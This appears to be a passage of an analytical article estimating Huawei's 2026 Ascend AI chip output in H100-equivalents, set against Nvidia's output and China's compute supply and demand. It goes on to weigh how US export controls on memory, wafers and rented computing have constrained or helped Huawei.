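| Chip | Number made in 2026 | H100s per chip | Total by arithmetic | Total by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 | 410,000 |
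| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.505 | 380,000 | 360,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.505 | 160,000 | 380,000 |
| All Ascends | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 | 1.15 million |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, with the average chip having the computing power of 3.9 H100s. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its chips would be six to seven times as fast on average.

### How far the result can move

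The next table changes one assumption at a time. Except in the last two rows, the shares are relative to Epoch AI's figure of 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia.

| Assumption | Ascend output in H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's median | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| Huawei ships all year at its first-half rate | 670,000 | 2.9% |
| Huawei makes 1 million chips (CFR's median case) | 650,000 | 2.8% |
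| Huawei makes 2 million chips (CFR's high case) | 1.3 million | 5.6% |
| Every 950 is the weaker 28-core version | 760,000 | 3.3% |
| All models run in FP8 | 710,000 | 3.1% |
| Software costs Ascends 24% of their speed | 670,000 | 2.9% |
| Software costs Ascends half their speed | 440,000 | 1.9% |
| Bandwidth replaces arithmetic | 1.15 million | 5.7% |
| Nvidia ships no Rubin chips in 2026 | 880,000 | 6.6% |

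In both of CFR's cases, half the chips are 910Cs and half are 950s. CFR itself put the high case at 4% of Nvidia's output because it expected Nvidia to make 6.75 million chips.

The 24% software discount comes from DeepSeek's reported finding that a 910C delivers 60% of an H100's inference performance, compared with 79% on paper. Huawei's own test on CloudMatrix would justify no discount. Training by a lab without Huawei's help might justify a larger one, and the table's 50% is only an illustration. The inference discount may be shrinking. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, reports that on 1 December DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on Ascends, so other companies can now start from a system that already handles real traffic.

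Huawei's output compares better with Nvidia's when measured by bandwidth instead of arithmetic, because Ascend chips have a lot of bandwidth relative to their arithmetic performance. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's 2026 chips have about as much total bandwidth as 20 million H100s. The 950PR limits how much this measure favors Huawei, since it makes up half of the Ascend chips but provides less than a third of their bandwidth.

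The estimate for Nvidia is uncertain too. A B300 counts as 2.3 H100s in FP8 and a Rubin as 8.8, so an average of 3.9 implies that about a quarter of Nvidia's chips this year are Rubins, but Rubin only began shipping late in 2026. If all 5.9 million chips were B300s, Nvidia's total would fall to 13.4 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's share would rise to 6.6%, slightly above the 6% upper end of Epoch AI's range.

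### The computing power China already has

Even if Ascend output equals only a small share of Nvidia's worldwide output, it can be a large share of China's supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled, made or rented, up to about the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
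| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Computing rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Ascends provide about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese-made H100-equivalents. They make up 39% of the computing power inside China and 25% of the total including rentals. Nvidia provides about half of the computing power inside China, and about two-thirds of the total if nearly all the rented chips are also Nvidia's.

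The smuggling estimate is one of the weakest inputs. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single alleged plot involving executives of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using that median would lower the Ascend's share inside China to 35%.

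Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and Ascends come to about 6% of the same world total. The two estimates only weakly confirm each other, because ChinaTalk took many of its numbers from Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia during the previous year as China's leading source of computing power, at least by rated speed.

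Nvidia's H20s alone gave China about twice the memory bandwidth of all the Ascends in ChinaTalk's count. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic throughput but 1.8 million in bandwidth. The Ascends are equivalent to about 900,000 H100s in bandwidth. A company that mainly generates text for users could therefore have lost more from the end of H20 sales than one would estimate from arithmetic throughput.

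IDC's shipment figures give a rough estimate of how much of that loss Huawei has made up. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer accelerators in China in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped up to 270,000 more. If the lost Nvidia shipments were all H20s and the additional Ascends matched Epoch AI's mix for 2026, Huawei's additional chips supplied about twice the lost arithmetic throughput but only a third of the lost bandwidth.

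Chip counts understate Huawei's lead over its Chinese rivals. By ChinaTalk's figures, an average Ascend counts as 0.56 of an H100 and an average chip from Alibaba's T-Head as 0.15. Li (2026) reported in July, in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, that Chinese suppliers together may already sell most of the accelerators in China. IDC put the five largest at 47% of shipments in the first half of the year, and it also tracks six smaller suppliers.

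### What China needs

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates China's compute from the work its AI systems do. It estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other uses need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. If deployed chips are busy 55% of the time, that requires the equivalent of 431,000 H100s. Training adds 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000.

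The article then divides this minimum of 558,000 by 20%, its estimate of the share of all Chinese chips in use at any moment, and gets 2.8 million, which matches the supply count. The match is weak evidence because the minimum already allows for idle time, so dividing by 20% counts some of that time twice. Applying the 20% only to chips that are running would give about 1.4 million. The 20% is also a guess; using 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

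The minimum is more useful for judging the Ascend. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output exceeds everything China needed to run and train its models at the time of the estimate. But demand is growing quickly. If the computing needed for inference doubles in a year, China needs 431,000 more H100-equivalents, about half of Huawei's annual output. If it grows fivefold, the yearly rate ChinaTalk gives for worldwide token use, China needs 1.7 million more, about twice Huawei's annual output. Huawei alone could meet the added demand if inference grew up to about threefold in a year and the chips reached their rated speed and suited the work.

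Two other sources of supply could matter as much as the Ascend. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November have about two-thirds of the arithmetic throughput of Huawei's 2026 output. Washington's limit of 100,000 for each of ten approved companies would allow a million H200s, which is more than Huawei's output by the same measure.

The American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts the other source, rented computing. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that the overseas computing available to Chinese companies would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027 (cited in Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). Replacing that growth alone would take two years of Ascend production at the 2026 rate.

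Chinese labs can probably use rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in reaching distant data centres, but a training run mostly exchanges data inside one data centre, and Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance trained its Seed models on an American cloud. Losing access to rented chips could therefore hurt training as well as inference. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that having less advanced computing could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model.

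### Memory, wafers and chip speed as separate limits

The next table estimates Huawei's 2026 output under different limits. The shares are again of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents.

| What limits output | Ascends | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM only (Epoch AI) | 240,000 950DTs | 120,000 | 0.5% |
| Chinese HBM only (Patel and colleagues) | 300,000 910Cs | 240,000 | 1% |
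| Chinese HBM and the 950PR's memory | 990,000 950s | 500,000 | 2.2% |
| All memory, including foreign HBM (Epoch AI's median) | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| SMIC's wafers only (Patel and colleagues) | 5 million 910Cs | 4 million | 17% |
| Chip speed only, with as many chips as Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.5 million | 15% |

Patel and colleagues' September 2025 forecast no longer holds because the 950PR adds 750,000 chips that probably don't use ordinary HBM. That number comes from a reported Huawei plan, so actual production could differ.

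The HBM part of the forecast has held up better. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 production of Ascends with HBM at only 750,000, slightly below the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues counted for 2025. All of the growth comes from the 950PR, which provides 43% of the year's arithmetic but is poorly suited to decode.

SMIC's wafer supply is a looser limit, though how much looser is uncertain. If the 950 has the same defect density as the 910C, this year's 1.5 million Ascends need about 6,000 wafers a month at a 40% yield on the 910C die, or just over 10,000 at a 20% yield. Even Nikkei's low estimate for all of China, almost 20,000 advanced wafers a month, would cover either amount, but at the 20% yield less than half would be left for phone processors and other companies' AI chips.

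Five million 910Cs would take about 35,000 wafers a month at the 40% yield. That is possible only if SMIC's capacity is close to the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected for 2026. With 20,000 wafers a month, all used for 910Cs, Huawei could make about 2.9 million.

Memory should matter less by 2028. For Ascends with Chinese HBM only, Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead in computing output into its lead in usable HBM and its lead in arithmetic per gigabyte of that memory. The last two columns each show Huawei's output if it closed one gap but not the other.

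| Year | Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | Nvidia's lead in arithmetic per GB | Huawei's share of Nvidia's output with equal HBM | Huawei's share with equal arithmetic per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | 37% | 1.4% |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | 11% | 9% |

In 2026, more memory would help Huawei far more than faster chips would. By 2028, closing either the memory gap or the chip-speed gap would bring Huawei's output to about a tenth of Nvidia's. If Huawei closes neither, its output would reach about 1% of Nvidia's, or 3.2% measured by bandwidth.

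The 2028 figures depend on Nvidia's plans for Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will give the chip relatively little memory, which raises its computing power per gigabyte. Huawei could do the same, but it would need more compute silicon for each gigabyte, and SMIC's wafer supply could again limit production.

Epoch AI also modeled a very optimistic case for 2030, in which China's HBM wafer starts are 18 times their level at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The case relies on guesses about the Ascend 980, whose specifications Huawei has not published.

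### Did the controls hold Huawei back or build its market?

American restrictions on Nvidia's chips give Chinese companies a reason to buy Ascends, while restrictions on HBM, chipmaking tools and TSMC's services reduce the number Huawei can make. Critics of the controls mostly point to the first effect, and supporters to the second.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly complained that the policy forced his company to hand a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei, according to 凤凰网. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) quotes him as calling the Chinese competitors "giants". Nvidia's falling market share supports him. Bernstein analysts put its share of China's AI chip market at 66% in 2024 and thought it could fall to about 8% in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. IDC put the share at 55% for 2025,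 according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, and at 34% for the first half of 2026.

Software is another sign that the restrictions have helped Huawei. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after its failed training run in 2025, but it has since built and published a set of tools for Ascends. DeepSeek would have had much less reason to do that work if it could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

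Huang has an obvious commercial interest in the argument. Beijing has also restricted his sales, holding back most of the H200s that Washington approved. Patel and colleagues also note that China wanted its own chip industry before the controls began and would keep building one even if Nvidia could sell freely. On that view, Nvidia's sales would only help Chinese AI companies until domestic chips were ready.

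China now seems more likely to be resisting Nvidia chips to protect demand for domestic ones than to negotiate for better ones. CFR argued in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips, but Beijing's reluctance to admit the much stronger H200 has since weakened that explanation. Chinese officials could still be holding out for Blackwell chips.

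The main evidence that export controls have held Huawei back is the memory shortage. Patel and colleagues' forecasts with and without the memory limit differ by about 3.7 million H100-equivalents, four times Huawei's expected output for 2026. While Huawei could get around the controls, it relied heavily on TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory, which suggests that Chinese suppliers could not have supported the same output. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made competing with Nvidia harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei.

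Those 3.7 million H100-equivalents don't measure Huawei's losses from the controls. The estimate holds only if SMIC would have given all its advanced capacity to Ascends and Huawei would have found buyers for them. Many Chinese companies would have preferred Nvidia's best chips if those had also been available. Huawei has also made up part of the memory shortage by designing a chip to work around it.

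CFR also suggests that the 950's lower total processing performance could mean Huawei is struggling to make advanced chips in China. The lower score is weak evidence of that, because the 950 has 40% less compute silicon than the 910C and still runs FP8 models faster.

Huawei's share of the Chinese market can grow while China has less computing power than it would have without the export controls. IDC's figures are consistent with this. Chinese customers received about 4 million accelerators in 2025 and about 2 million in the first half of 2026, so the annual rate hardly grew even though Huawei's shipments nearly doubled. Without the controls, they would probably have received more chips and more powerful ones, but fewer from Huawei.

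The November rule on rented computing increases demand for Ascends when Huawei cannot supply many more. Investors expect Chinese suppliers to benefit, and Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reports a surge in the shares of Ascend parts suppliers. But an analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Extra orders will therefore raise prices before output.

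The strongest form of Huang's case is that, over several years, higher prices and guaranteed customers could fund more memory and chip factories. The size of that effect depends on whether CXMT and SMIC can keep getting equipment. If Congress passes the MATCH Act and allied governments enforce it, Chinese suppliers could have the money to expand but be unable to buy the machines they need.
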